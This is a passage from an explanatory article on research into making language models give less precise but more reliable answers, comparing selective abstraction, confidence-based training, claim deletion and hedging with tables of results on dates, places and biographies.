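GPT-5.2 had the largest improvement on biographies, but it was also the only model whose original answers the judge preferred. It started with far fewer errors than gpt-oss-120b, so a large percentage improvement removed relatively few. In many of the pairs that the edited version lost, the judge found both versions about equally correct, and the original had more detail. This is modest evidence that the method is most useful for models that make many mistakes. There were only 20 pairs per model and the judge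 was an AI, though a person who rated 30 of the pairs agreed with it on 25.

Six other methods competed with selective abstraction besides deletion. The closest let the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without a series of versions to choose from. Selective abstraction's area was 7% to 8% smaller on average, although free rewriting was marginally better for gpt-oss-120b's biographies. The other five were:

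- asking the model to revise its whole answer
- asking for several rounds of revision
- telling the model in advance to be only as specific as its confidence allowed
- merging five sampled answers
- having the model verify its own answer

At equal coverage, selective abstraction had a lower error rate in every comparison except one, with gpt-oss-20b's revised LongFact answers.

High thresholds can produce odd prose. With a threshold of 98, a biography of the film director George Cukor ended with "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." The share of unsupported claims fell from 70% to 17%, but only 18% of the information was left.

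Editing claims separately can also mislead. Qwen3-30B wrote that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, had raised $115 million in eight weeks and an additional $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90, editing removed the first amount but kept the second, so the text implies that the campaign raised $2.8 million, when it actually raised about $115 million. Goren and colleagues checked ten biographies for claims that had lost their context and found only 4 unclear cases among 114 linked pairs of claims. But they looked for claims that had become hard to interpret, so their check could miss sentences like the one about $2.8 million, which is clear but misleading.

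### Training a model to choose the level

Selective abstraction leaves the model unchanged. In 2024, Yona and colleagues suggested that training could teach a model to choose the right level of precision directly. Experiments by Srinivas and colleagues on the "Gricean retreat" give some reason to expect this to work, since they found internal signals of familiarity and specificity that had little effect on what models wrote. Lukas Ellinger and Georg Groh tried such training in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, released in November 2026.

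They asked four models for the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 well-known people, 20 times per question. The training answer was the most precise one that at least 16 of the 20 replies supported, or "I don't know" if there was none. Gemma 4 31B, for example, originally said that the director David Lean died on 20 April 1991. All 20 of its sampled replies agreed on the month, so it learned to say "in April 1991", which is correct because Lean died on 16 April.

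A smaller set of training examples covered other kinds of fact, such as who founded a company. For these, Ellinger and Groh tested at different levels of precision whether a model gave the right answer a higher probability than 20 wrong ones. They then trained it to give the answer at the most precise level where it did.

Ordinary right-or-wrong grading often gives a coarser answer nothing, so they also devised a score that gives it partial credit. The score for a correct date depends on how far it narrows down a period of 1,000 years:

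score = log(1,000 / years remaining) / log(1,000 / (1/365))

A correct day earns 1, a month 0.733, a year 0.539, a decade 0.360 and a century 0.180. "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1 at any level. The next table applies these scores to the Marta Ellingsen example. It uses the same chances as before for the full date and the year, and invented chances for the decade and century.

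| Answer | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "3 May 1884" | 18% | −0.64 |
| "In 1884" | 90% | 0.39 |
| "In the 1880s" | 96% | 0.31 |
| "In the nineteenth century" | 99% | 0.17 |
| "I don't know" | | 0 |

The year is the best answer under this rule, and would remain so until the full date was about 69% likely to be right. Unlike a penalty for wrong answers alone, the rule gives a higher score to "in 1884" than to guessing the full date or not answering. It also discourages vaguer answers such as "in the nineteenth century".

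As a comparison, Ellinger and Groh cut every date in each untrained model's answers to one fixed level of precision, which they chose afterwards to give the best score. For Ministral 3 3B, cutting dates to the year raised accuracy from 38% to 75%, so the model had often given the right year in a wrong date. Some of the rise may come from historical figures for whom Wikidata records only a year, since a more precise answer about them counted as wrong.

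| Model | Accuracy on dates: untrained | Fixed level | Trained | Score per 100 dates: untrained | Fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8% | 87.1% | 56.0% | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 74.5% | 69.5% | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 84.0% | 70.1% | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 62.6% | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

The fixed level was the century for LFM and the year for the others. It gave the highest accuracy for every model, as expected, since it discards every day and month. But the three smaller models scored higher after training than with the fixed level, because they kept some of the days they had right, though LFM's advantage was negligible. Gemma scored higher than it had before training, but would have scored nearly twice as much by always giving the year.

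Training raised the three smaller models' scores on places and slightly lowered Gemma's. Ministral's accuracy on places fell from 44% to 32% while its score rose, which means it also gave fewer wrong answers. Telling the models to give a broader answer when unsure did little for dates, but it worked better than training for Gemma on places.

Ellinger and Groh also tested the models on kinds of questions that were not in the training data, such as who wrote a book or who is married to whom. After training, all four gave more correct answers. For instance, LFM's answer to who wrote the *Henriade*, which is by Voltaire, changed from Jean Racine to "a French author". But Gemma often did worse under a rule that ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Its reply from before training ranked higher in 1,103 cases, about 47% of the total, while its reply from after training ranked higher in only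 14%. In 916 of the 1,103 cases, Gemma had abstained before training and gave a wrong answer afterward.

The training examples may explain this, because few of them taught Gemma to decline. Its replies agreed with one another so often that "I don't know" was the target for only 105 of its 4,339 questions about people, compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM. Ellinger and Groh suspect that the 16-of-20 rule, which they applied to all four models, encouraged answers despite some disagreement among replies, but they didn't retrain with a stricter rule.

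The preference rule itself favors vague answers. Generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained, even though that reply would not help a reader who asks who wrote a book.

### Leaving doubtful claims out

Luo and colleagues' calibration-aware generation, which trains a model to label its reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable, mainly drops doubtful details. For the training examples, VeriScore searched the web for support for each step, and GPT-5 then rewrote the model's original answer, removing or toning down whatever came from unreliable steps. The method did not include a series of less precise versions of each detail, so whether an answer kept the year from a doubtful birth date depended on how GPT-5 rewrote it.

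This training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a combined measure of precision and recall across five sets of prompts from 61.5 to 71.8, and Qwen3-8B's from 65.6 to 69.1. A second round of training, in which Qwen3-8B learned from a larger model, raised its score to 70.6. The Qwen models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter, and their responses took 21% to 37% less time to generate. Since the measure includes recall and the scores rose, much of the removed text can't have been supported information.

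The labels affect the answer. The model wrote longer answers when Luo and colleagues changed unreliable labels to reliable, and shorter ones when they did the reverse.

Readers differ in how much risk of error they will accept. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user request a minimum share of correct facts, such as 90%. They had Mistral-7B write biographies, then removed the claims it was least confident in until the rest met a given target, as measured by FActScore. They then trained the model on these shortened biographies, with the target stated in the prompt. The table shows how many new biographies met the target.

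| Share of correct facts requested | No request | Request in the prompt only | Request after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

The request alone had no useful effect. Training helped, but more than three quarters of the biographies still missed every target. The trained model met the strictest target most often, probably because it wrote much less, so a user who wanted 90% would have done better to ask for 100%.

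Goren and colleagues control the error rate of selective abstraction in a similar way. They check a sample of answers and find, for each claim, the lowest threshold that leaves a correct version. For a target error rate of 10%, they then choose a threshold high enough for about 90% of the claims. The average error rate on new answers was close to the target. This guarantee is weaker than the one Gong and colleagues test, because some answers can have error rates well above the 10% average.

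### "Probably 14 March 1879"

Hedging keeps the precise answer and adds a warning. Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that the warning should be faithful, meaning that it matches the model's own uncertainty about that answer. The model should state an answer plainly if it would probably give the same one when asked again, and add "probably" or "I'm not sure" if it might well give a different one. A model could in principle meet this standard without being able to distinguish its true answers from its false ones, because the standard concerns only the model's consistency. Yona and colleagues say that current models do poorly at this, though special prompts and training have shown promise.

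Suppose someone asks a model 20 times when Albert Einstein was born, and it answers "14 March 1879" 12 times. If the other eight answers give different days in 1879, only the day is in doubt. If they are spread over the 1870s, the year is in doubt too. "Probably 14 March 1879" would be a faithful answer in both cases, so a reader couldn't tell which case applied. Ellinger and Groh criticize hedges for this reason. Under their 16-of-20 rule, the model would say "in 1879" in the first case and "in the 1870s" in the second.

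A less precise answer, such as "in 1879", omits the day the model rated most likely, which someone with access to a birth register could have checked in a minute. Readers can't tell that anything is missing, since a writer who knew the exact date might also give just the year. "Probably 14 March 1879" gives them a specific date and a reason to check it.

A sentence can give a less precise answer and then hedge the more precise one, as in "He was born in 1879, probably on 14 March." Ellinger and Groh suggest combining the two approaches in future work. The combined sentence suits someone researching a family tree, but a biography with forty claims would be tiring to read if half of them also came with a hedged version.

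### Computing time and confident errors

Splitting, rating and rewriting an answer takes extra computation. In a test on ten biographies, selective abstraction raised gpt-oss-120b's average time from 109 seconds to 281, and gpt-oss-20b's from 8.5 to 80, even with many steps running in parallel. Letting the models reason for longer took a similar amount of time and generally removed fewer errors. Ellinger and Groh's method needs 20 replies per question to prepare the training data, but the trained model answers only once.

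The model's confidence ratings are also imperfect. In gpt-oss-120b's biographies, a correct claim had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one 74% of the time. At that level, withholding doubtful answers sacrifices many correct ones. Coarser answers lose less correct information, because a model that wrongly doubts a correct birthday drops the day but keeps the year. When Goren and colleagues used word probabilities instead of stated confidence, error rates were worse overall, but making claims coarser still beat deleting them by about 27%.

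A threshold does not filter out errors that the model makes with high confidence. At a threshold of 75, the biography of Cukor no longer included a false birthday and said only that he was born in the 1890s, which is correct. But it still said that he died on 11 August 1993 and directed *Bringing Up Baby*. He died in January 1983, and Howard Hawks directed the film.

Training on agreement has the same weakness. Gemma first gave the chemist Harold Urey's birth date as 29 January 1898. All 20 of its sampled replies gave 1898, so after training its answer was "in 1898". Urey was born on 29 April 1893. The new answer is less precise but still wrong, and it may be more convincing because giving only the year looks cautious. A faithful hedge wouldn't help either, since a model that gives the same year every time has no uncertainty to express. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes"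 and say that only better knowledge can correct them.

Luo and colleagues label claims using web searches, so their training can mark a claim as unreliable even if the model repeats it every time. This would help with new questions only if confident errors differ from correct answers in some way the model can detect, and Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on strong associations look much like correct answers inside the model. Searching the web while answering would be a more direct remedy, but Yona and colleagues expect a model's uncertainty to guide when it searches, and a model that is confident in 1898 would not look Urey up.
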